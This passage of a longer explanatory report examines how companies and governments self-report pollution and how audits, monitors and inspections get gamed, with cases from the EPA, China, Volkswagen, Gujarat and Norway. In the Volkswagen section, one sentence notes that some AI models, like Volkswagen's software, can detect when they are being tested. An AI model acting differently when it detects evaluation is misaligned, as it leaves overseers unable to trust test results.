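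These terms suit paperwork violations well. The telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which saved it only $52,264. EPA waived the gravity part of the fine, which was $2.38 million. Confessing made financial sense if GTE thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2 percent. By contrast, a factory that saved $60,000 by not replacing a filter and faces a $40,000 gravity penalty would gain financially from confessing only if that chance is above 60 percent.

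The inequality leaves out some costs that also discourage companies from reporting illegal emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that neighbours and other private parties can sue more easily over emissions than over a form that a company filed late. A company must also find a violation before it can report it, and missing forms are probably cheaper to find than leaks. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities.

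### What companies confessed

Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained EPA's records of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations. They compared these with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

| | Confessed under the Audit Policy | Found by EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
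| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The $17,800 covers only cases that EPA decided itself. In the cases it took to court, the average was $527,236.

A missing form can matter, for example to firefighters who need to know which chemicals are in a burning building. But self-reported violations generally carried lower fines, even when Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations of the same law. Under the hazardous-waste law, the average fine was $468 for self-reported violations and $20,537 for violations in cases that EPA brought and decided itself.

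These figures don't prove that companies hid their serious violations. EPA looks for serious violations, so the ones it finds are not a fair sample of all violations, and paperwork failures may make up much more than 17 percent of the total. Some companies may also have found illegal emissions, stopped them and told nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico say this might well count as a success, although the company would get no credit for it under the Audit Policy.

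A company that reports a missing form may have a good system for finding its own faults, in which case EPA can safely inspect it less. Or it may be offering what Pfaff and Sanchirico call a "red herring" to gain goodwill and keep inspectors away from something worse. The large share of paperwork violations among those reported fits the second explanation, but the way EPA calculates its discounts would produce the same pattern among companies with nothing else to hide.

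### Whether inspections prompt confessions

If the inequality describes how companies behave, companies that regulators inspect frequently should disclose violations more often. Stafford tested this with the records of about 631,000 hazardous-waste sites, of which only 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Sites were more likely to disclose if regulators had inspected them in more of the previous five years, and less likely if regulators had not inspected them at all in that time, which was true of almost 90 percent of sites.

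Smaller penalties also seemed to encourage disclosure. State laws that gave disclosers immunity from civil penalties roughly doubled a typical site's chance of disclosing, from a base of only about 0.02 percent. Laws that only kept a company's audit documents confidential made no significant difference.

Disclosures were probably a tiny fraction of violations. Inspectors found violations at about a third of the sites they visited in 2001. They tend to choose sites they suspect, so the rate elsewhere was probably lower. But even if only 3 percent of all the sites had a violation, that would be about 19,000 sites, and the 325 disclosers would be less than 2 percent of them. Many of the others may not have known about their violations.

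The low chance of inspection may explain much of this failure to report. A typical site had a 1.87 percent chance of being inspected in the following year. Even if inspectors never missed a violation, a site that faced a $100,000 fine and considered only that year would gain from confessing only if the reduced penalty was below $1,870.

Sites that are inspected often may also break more rules, and so have more violations to disclose. Stafford could not observe undiscovered violations and warns that this limits what the disclosure results can show. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reduces the problem by studying only companies known to have broken the law. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use the policy and whose violations were discovered in other ways. It finds no evidence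 that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and concludes that EPA can do relatively little to encourage disclosure.

But that comparison is also biased, because regulators presumably discovered many of the second group's violations through inspections. Those companies would therefore have had many inspections even if inspections do encourage others to confess. Most of the research suggests that they do. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarize earlier studies as showing that companies confess when they fear getting caught. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken certain enforcement measures against them. A link between inspections and confessions is therefore likely, but measuring it well would require randomly assigned inspections.

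### What disclosers gained and how they behaved afterwards

In 1986, the EPA declined to promise fewer inspections to companies that audit themselves. Stafford found that companies that disclosed violations got fewer anyway. On average, a disclosure in 2001 cut a site's chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths, and sites with a bad record benefited most.

| Typical site | Chance of inspection in 2002 without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
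|---|---|---|
| No violation found from 1997 to 2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found | 15.33% | 0.08% |

This makes a red herring profitable. If the factory in the earlier example reports a minor violation and its chance of getting caught falls by four-fifths, from 0.2 to 0.04, the expected cost of a new $100,000 violation drops from $20,000 to $4,000. Stafford calls the quiet period after a disclosure an "enforcement holiday". In a later theoretical paper, *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, she shows that such leniency leads companies to look for and fix more accidental violations, but may also lead them to take less care to obey the law.

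The direction of Stafford's result is more believable than its size. Only 325 sites disclosed violations, and they chose to do so. To adjust for this self-selection, Stafford had to assume that state immunity laws influence disclosures but not inspections. Among the largest producers of hazardous waste, the effect was only marginally significant. Inspecting so few sites less often would also do little damage, since regulators had not inspected almost nine in ten of all sites for five years.

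Fewer inspections also fit the favourable reading, because a regulator should spend less time on a company that has really improved. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves had better compliance and environmental performance afterwards. They concluded that these companies deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

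This is the best evidence that disclosure can indicate real self-policing. Better compliance records alone would be weak evidence, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. Better environmental performance is stronger evidence, although companies often supply their own pollution figures. The companies that chose to disclose might also have improved without the policy, for example because they had just hired a better environmental manager.

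A facility's past behaviour may indicate whether its disclosures are sincere. In a 2008 working paper with the same main title, Toffel and Short found that accidents and other abnormal events causing toxic pollution became less common, on average, at facilities that committed to policing themselves. Regulators also scrutinised these facilities less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either at facilities with a history of problems.

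That partly conflicts with Stafford's finding that sites with bad records gained the most leniency. If Stafford's result and the working paper's finding on pollution are both right, regulators gave the most relief to facilities that showed no sign of improving. A regulator could avoid this by reducing inspections only for self-reporting facilities with clean past records.

Even those companies may need some watching. Short and Toffel later studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. According to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, regulators' attention did more to make companies follow through than threats of punishment. Cutting inspections of a self-reporting company by four-fifths could therefore remove one of its main reasons to keep its promise.

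### Confession when enforcement weakens

EPA still offered the Audit Policy's discounts in June 2026, but the threat of enforcement behind them has probably weakened. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) describes an agency that emphasizes cooperation over enforcement. The law firm Butler Snow, in *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, presents the change as a chance for companies to get significant penalty relief. Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, describes it as a retreat from the agency's role of protecting clean air and water.

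Large penalty discounts may not keep companies reporting their own violations if they no longer expect inspections. Suppose a company can report a violation and pay a reduced penalty of $15,000, or stay quiet and risk a $100,000 fine. If it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, reporting saves it $5,000 on average. If the chance falls to 10 percent, staying quiet saves it $5,000 on average.

EPA could respond by cutting the reduced penalty below $10,000, but then the company would have less reason to obey the law at all.

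## Reported pollution compared with measured pollution

Some factories disclose individual violations to EPA, but many more report a yearly figure for the pollution they released, which can sometimes be checked against measurements. These checks have found large errors, though some of the largest came from faulty formulas rather than lying.

### Toxic releases from US factories

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress made US manufacturers tell the public which toxic chemicals they release. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, explain that a plant must report if it has more than 10 full-time employees and uses or makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. About 23,000 facilities reported releases in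 1999, and total reported releases were about 40 percent lower than in 1988.

Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them. EPA staff call some plants to verify their figures, concentrating on those with the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. A medium-sized plant that understates its releases by the same proportion every year might never get a call.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA air monitors. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar ones. The difference is hard to convert into an amount of unreported pollution because plants report pounds per year, while a monitor measures the concentration at one spot, which also depends on the wind and other nearby sources.

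De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many large sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begins with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. People who make up numbers rarely reproduce it. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately. But figures from honest plants could also fail to fit if the plants rounded their estimates or all used the same crude formula.

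The test can also miss cheating. If every plant reported half of its true emissions, the figures would still follow Benford's law. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that the total releases of 7,684 facilities in flood-prone areas fit the pattern, and took this as a sign that errors and manipulation are not widespread. That conclusion is too strong, because the test would miss uniform underreporting and because adding up all of a facility's chemicals could hide false figures for one of them.

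Other checks gave mixed results. According to Currie and Schmieder, an audit of plants reporting large changes found that real changes in operations and production explained over 90 percent of the reductions, while another study found systematic underreporting in the aluminium industry. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures became more accurate after EPA changed its rules in 2001, although the study also relied on digit patterns.

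### Methane from US oil and gas

For methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, the main problem is the formula used to estimate emissions. The official US inventory has largely counted the industry's wells, valves and other equipment and multiplied each count by an average leak rate from earlier measurements. This method works badly when a few sites leak enormous amounts.

Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites. Of these, 990 leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour and the other 10 leak 200 kilograms each, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. Even if engineers measure and report honestly, a random sample of 30 sites has about a 74 percent chance of missing all 10 large leaks. Using the sample average, they would then estimate the region's total at 1,000 kilograms an hour, about a third of the real figure.

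Evan Sherwin and co-authors (2024) combined nearly one million aerial measurements of oil and gas sites in six US regions, which produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29 percent of its gas. They used simulations to estimate the smaller leaks. The share of gas production that escaped ranged from 0.75 percent in one gas-rich region to 9.63 percent in a fast-growing oil region. The average was about 3 percent, roughly three times the official estimate. Gabrielle Petron, a scientist not involved in the study, told the Associated Press (2024) that most official accounting ignores the largest leaks.

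EDF, an environmental group that campaigns for tighter methane rules, measured the industry's emissions itself and put them at more than four times EPA's estimate. It also found that losses varied by region, from under 1 percent of production to nearly 8 percent. The two surveys covered different areas, so it isn't surprising that their multiples differ.

Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford University, told the Associated Press that the industry emits far more than companies or government agencies "admit". The aerial surveys can't establish the concealment that word implies. A company that applied the official formula perfectly would still have reported too little. To show dishonesty, an investigator would need evidence that a company knew about a particular leak and left it out. Companies have some reason to repair leaks, because they lose gas they could have sold, but the formula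 gave them little reason to look for leaks it did not count.

EPA tried to correct part of this in 2024, when it required oil and gas companies to report unusually large releases from 2025 and let them use more direct measurements. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. EPA said the proposal would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. It would also leave outside researchers with fewer company figures to check.

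Satellites can find large leaks without a company's cooperation, but they have trouble with clouds and small leaks, and they can break. EDF launched a satellite, MethaneSAT, in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025. The United Nations Environment Programme still alerts governments and companies to large leaks that other satellites detect. In October 2025 it reported that only 12 percent of its alerts had received a response, up from 1 percent a year earlier.

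### Chinese cities before and after automation

In China, researchers could distinguish falsified figures from instrument errors. City officials had a strong motive to report clean air, because their promotion depended partly on meeting pollution targets. Until about 2013, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or enter a lower number.

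The central government then connected the monitors to a network that sends readings to it and the public in real time. Cities had to join by deadlines, the first on January 1, 2013, and the second a year later. The equipment for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) stayed the same, so if officials had been reporting honestly, the figures should not have jumped on the day a city joined.

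Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, tested this at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. When stations were automated, reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after automation, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no jump at the same time, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

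The size of the gap depends on how the researchers calculated it.

| Comparison | Rise in reported PM10 (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| All stations together | 35 |
| Only the 84 cities that joined on their deadline | 57 |
| Average of separate estimates for 74 cities | 28.9 |
| The same average, giving more weight to precise estimates | 17.1 |

Cities that didn't join on their deadline might have picked a date when the air was about to improve, to hide the jump in reported pollution, so Greenstone and colleagues looked separately at those that did. They also used satellite and weather data to reconstruct earlier pollution levels. They estimated that the true average was 29 percent above the reported one, which would mean the old reports had left out a little over a fifth of the pollution.

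The jump in reported PM10 after automation was statistically significant in only 33 of the 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates, and it tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities. The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate underreporting. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had little to gain from lowering the figures for other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent after automation, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

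The false figures may have harmed people who relied on them. Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

With automated monitoring, a city official or an auditor paid by a factory can no longer write down a lower number, but people can still change the air around the monitor. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues think this may be less common than false reporting was. The new network raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations differ, which should catch tampering at one station unless someone tampers with the others too.

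### American air on unmonitored days

Even an accurate reading can mislead if people know when the monitor will be on. In the United States, EPA judges whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Because staff must collect a filter from each monitor and send it to a laboratory, many monitors run only one day in six, on dates that EPA publishes before the year begins.

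Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. There was also no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap around a one-day-in-six monitor disappeared when it was retired from EPA's network.

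The average effect is tiny compared with China's, but it exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a 7 percent gap lasted all year and applied equally at ground level, a county with a true average of 15.3 would record about 14.5 and pass. The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

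Factories seldom know how close a county is to its limit, but local governments do. Zou found that on monitored days, these governments were about 10 percent more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings seem to have depended on the schedule, so warnings can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more likely in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and could more easily cut back for a day.

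More frequent monitoring reduces gaming. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at such sites when no daily monitor was nearby. In 1993 EPA estimated that a daily monitor cost $41,000 a year and one that measured every sixth day cost $21,000. Across roughly 600 sites, the six-day schedule saved about $12 million a year. Unannounced dates would also have made gaming harder, but EPA wanted to avoid the cost of administering a random schedule.

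Continuous monitors solve the timing problem only if they stay on. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local agencies switched monitors off when they expected bad air, and found groups of monitors that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator could remove the incentive to switch monitors off by counting missing readings as high ones.

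The location of monitors also affects the results. The US network had about 1,200 sites in some 600 counties, or roughly two per county, so moving one monitor upwind of a factory could change a county's result even if every reading were accurate. Indexes and reporting lists can also omit pollutants. China's official index left out the finest and most harmful particles until 2012, and Currie and Schmieder point out that American plants may switch from chemicals on the reporting list to unlisted ones.

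### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen built diesel cars that could detect when they were being tested, as some AI models can. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that its exhaust meets legal limits. The standard test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

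The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and more precise or fully automatic ones would have given the same clean result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by having engineers at West Virginia University fit portable equipment to the exhaust pipes of three diesel cars and measure emissions during ordinary driving on American roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' results.

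Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still exceeded emissions limits. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat the tests.

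On-road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because traffic, hills and temperature affect the result. Regulators have therefore kept the laboratory test and added others. In 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars in ways they could not predict, and from 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads.

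## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

Unlike the engineers who exposed Volkswagen, most outside auditors depend for work on the companies they check, because those companies choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. With the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed the audit rules for about half of 473 factories, picked at random, and kept the old rules for the rest. Because the choice was random, the two groups should have been alike apart from the rules.

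### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm every year. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and report to the factory and the regulator.

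The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

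But prices suggested many auditors were not doing the work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Factories could shop around for a favourable report, and an auditor who skipped the measurements could offer the lowest price.

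The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator was not following up on them, but the court refused.

### The new rules

The 473 factories were all the small and medium-sized ones in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under new rules, which differed from the old ones in four ways:

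- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
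- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges audited only a more polluting class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings of that pollutant vary, and averaged the results. A reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low, so careless auditors could still score well if their errors did not favour the factory.

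### How many readings were false

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories still under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors or use the results to judge them.

The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 percent of factories as within the limit, including 73 percent between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 41 percent within the limit and 19 percent in that upper range. Auditors seem to have made up figures that were just low enough to pass, perhaps because a very low figure might have looked suspicious.

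Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by about 80 percent. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the detection and false-assurance rates, assuming that each reading counts as a separate report and that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
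| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Detection rate | 35% | 86% |
| False-assurance rate | 34% | 8% |

Auditors under the old rules reported only about a third of violations, even though every factory had an outside auditor. The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors working under them still placed 39 percent of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

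Some auditors may have honestly reported readings that the back-checks later contradicted. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day and turn them down before the unannounced back-check. That would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or how auditors could charge less than the measurements cost. When choosing which factories to back-check under the old rules, the researchers also favoured those whose auditors worked under both sets of rules, so the 29 percent figure may not apply to every auditor in Gujarat.

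### The same auditors under both sets of rules

Audit firms volunteered to work under the new rules. If only the most honest or skilled firms had volunteered, reports would have become more accurate without anyone changing their behaviour. But many firms also kept their own clients under the old rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both.

These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a factory under the new rules than when they audited one under the old rules. Dirtier factories do not explain the difference, since the researchers had assigned factories to the new rules at random and pollution at those factories later fell. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with back-checks, they again found more accurate reporting under the new rules, but the sample was small and the difference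 was not statistically significant.

The comparison also makes some other explanations unlikely. If the higher fee had let audit firms buy better equipment, or if they had become more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, their reports should have improved at all their factories. If an auditor reports accurately at one factory and falsely at another, lack of training is not the main problem.

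### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. A factory could no longer count on a clean report, so it had more reason to reduce its pollution.

The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four researchers belong to, describes a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants, which hides this difference. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also made the estimated drop larger. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against a cap because these factories had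 long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants too.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by about three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and many remained far above the limit. For example, the limit for one common measure of water pollution was 30 milligrams per litre, but back-checks averaged 191 at factories whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would have lowered that average by about 43 milligrams per litre.

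The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. A moderately dirty factory therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the new rules might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

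About 30 percent of factories under the new rules filed no audit each year, and the figures under the old rules were similar. Random assignment of auditors does not help if the worst polluters can avoid filing.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. The cost estimate includes the factory's spending on new pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it, and the benefit estimate depends on uncertain estimates of how much harm the pollution does.

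### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, flat pay and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There were too few factories to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own:

- With higher pay but no back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still make up the readings.
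- With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients.
- With random assignment but no fixed fee, the price might not cover the cost of the measurements.

These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. To support the first, Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

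Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some idea of its effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when accuracy pay began. Auditors probably became more honest, since the factories had no obvious reason to become dirtier. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and more audit firms had joined. Either could have contributed to the jump.

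There is also weak evidence that back-checks work on their own. Late in the study, audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old rules began to report more accurately at such factories, probably because they realised that someone might check those readings too.

Back-checks only work where a second team can repeat the measurement. Random assignment may also cost more where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, so for financial audits Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time. They also warn that the effects in Gujarat might have faded after two years, for example if back-checkers had begun to collude with the auditors.

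### What Gujarat and other states did next

According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, the regulator approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The scheme included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. From March 2015, software assigned auditors across the state, so that neither they nor the regulator's staff could influence the choice. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions paying auditors for accuracy in its account of the scheme, or gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since.

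The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls the old system a "straw-man" and doubts that anyone needed a long, expensive experiment to show that independent auditors do better. gulzar05 also argues that some Indian states already commonly used random assignment for small public works, such as school buildings. But most financial auditors still work for companies that choose and pay them, so the old system was hardly unusual. The experiment also showed how large the problem was, which nobody could have known from common sense. Even gulzar05 credits the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

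Gujarat may have been an unusually easy place for such a reform. Industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system was not working, and a court had ordered the audits. Companies that are happy with their auditors would probably resist more.

Other parts of India have copied some of the changes. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to pick auditors at random and pay them itself, while factories pay a set yearly fee. It also exempted one category of factories from routine inspections if they submit an audit, a change the Gujarat experiment did not test. If those audits are inaccurate, the board will have fewer inspections of its own to catch the errors.

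In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. But another clause refers to audits assigned by a project's owner, and the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and unclear authority could make the auditors less credible. A company that pays its auditor directly could offer extra money for a favorable report, even if it did not choose the auditor.

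### Factory auditors' pay, training and experience

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for other differences between the audits.

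| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported (average 6.5 per audit) |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| All women, compared with all men | 0.35 more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | Nearly 0.5 more |

Teams with a longer-serving auditor also reported more violations, though each extra year made less difference. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

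Who paid the auditor made much less difference in this study than the whole package of changes did in Gujarat. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid often had little control over the audit. All the data came from one auditing company, so they can't show what happens when a factory switches to a more lenient one. Choosing the auditor may therefore matter more than paying for the audit, but the study can't separate the two effects.

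The study did not randomly assign auditors or payment, although language skills and availability largely determined which auditors went where. It also had no back-checks, so an auditor who reported more violations may have been more thorough, or just stricter about minor ones. Short and colleagues recommend that brands rotate individual auditors and insist on well-trained ones. Brands can do both, since an auditor can have long experience without having visited a particular factory before.

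### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

The Gujarat experiment compared two kinds of outside audit, whereas *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) compared self-assessment with inspection. Norway's environmental regulator wanted to know whether companies on a list of about 2,000 importers of Asian goods, such as toys and electronics, were following rules on hazardous substances. From 2008 to 2010 it randomly chose some companies to inspect and others to audit themselves. Companies auditing themselves filled in a form and mailed it back, and officials filled in the same form during inspections.

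The regulator found at least one violation in 54 percent of the 114 inspections but in only 30 percent of the 420 self-audits. Because it chose the companies at random, the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. If the inspectors found every company with a violation, the self-audits detected about 56 percent of such companies. If the inspectors missed some, the self-audits detected a smaller share.

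Telle describes the gap as evasion but acknowledges that some companies may not have understood the rules. A visiting official may also notice things that a company would not think to write down.

Checks also seemed to improve later behaviour. The regulator found violations at 41 percent of companies that had not had an audit of either kind in the previous year, and at 26 percent of those that had. The difference was larger after an inspection (28 percentage points) than after a self-audit (12 points). Self-assessment may therefore do some good even when the answers are unreliable, perhaps because companies have to read the rules to fill in the form.

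The regulator also sent a random group of companies a letter warning that it would carry out more audits, but the letter had no measurable effect. Norwegian officials usually begin with a warning and punish only companies that fail to respond, so a company could wait for an inspector to find a problem before fixing it. As in Gujarat, a higher chance of discovery may change little if the first discovery carries almost no penalty.

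Because inspections are expensive, Telle suggests that regulators could require companies to hire a consultant to carry out or approve their self-audits. Gujarat's old system worked much like that, and its auditors missed about two thirds of violations.

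## Voluntary safety codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

The factories in Gujarat and the importers in Norway answered to government regulators. But some industries have written their own safety codes, usually after a disaster at one company turned the public against the whole industry. The US chemical industry did so after the Bhopal leak, and the US nuclear industry did so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a reactor core partly melted. Chemical companies assessed themselves, while nuclear companies sent inspectors into each other's plants.

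### What chemical companies promised

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the failures of careless companies also hurt careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

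The code contained more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). They covered pollution, worker safety, emergencies and dealings with customers, but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices.

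Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

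### Why dirtier companies joined

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than similar companies or worked in a dirtier part of the chemical industry. Large companies and well-known ones were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

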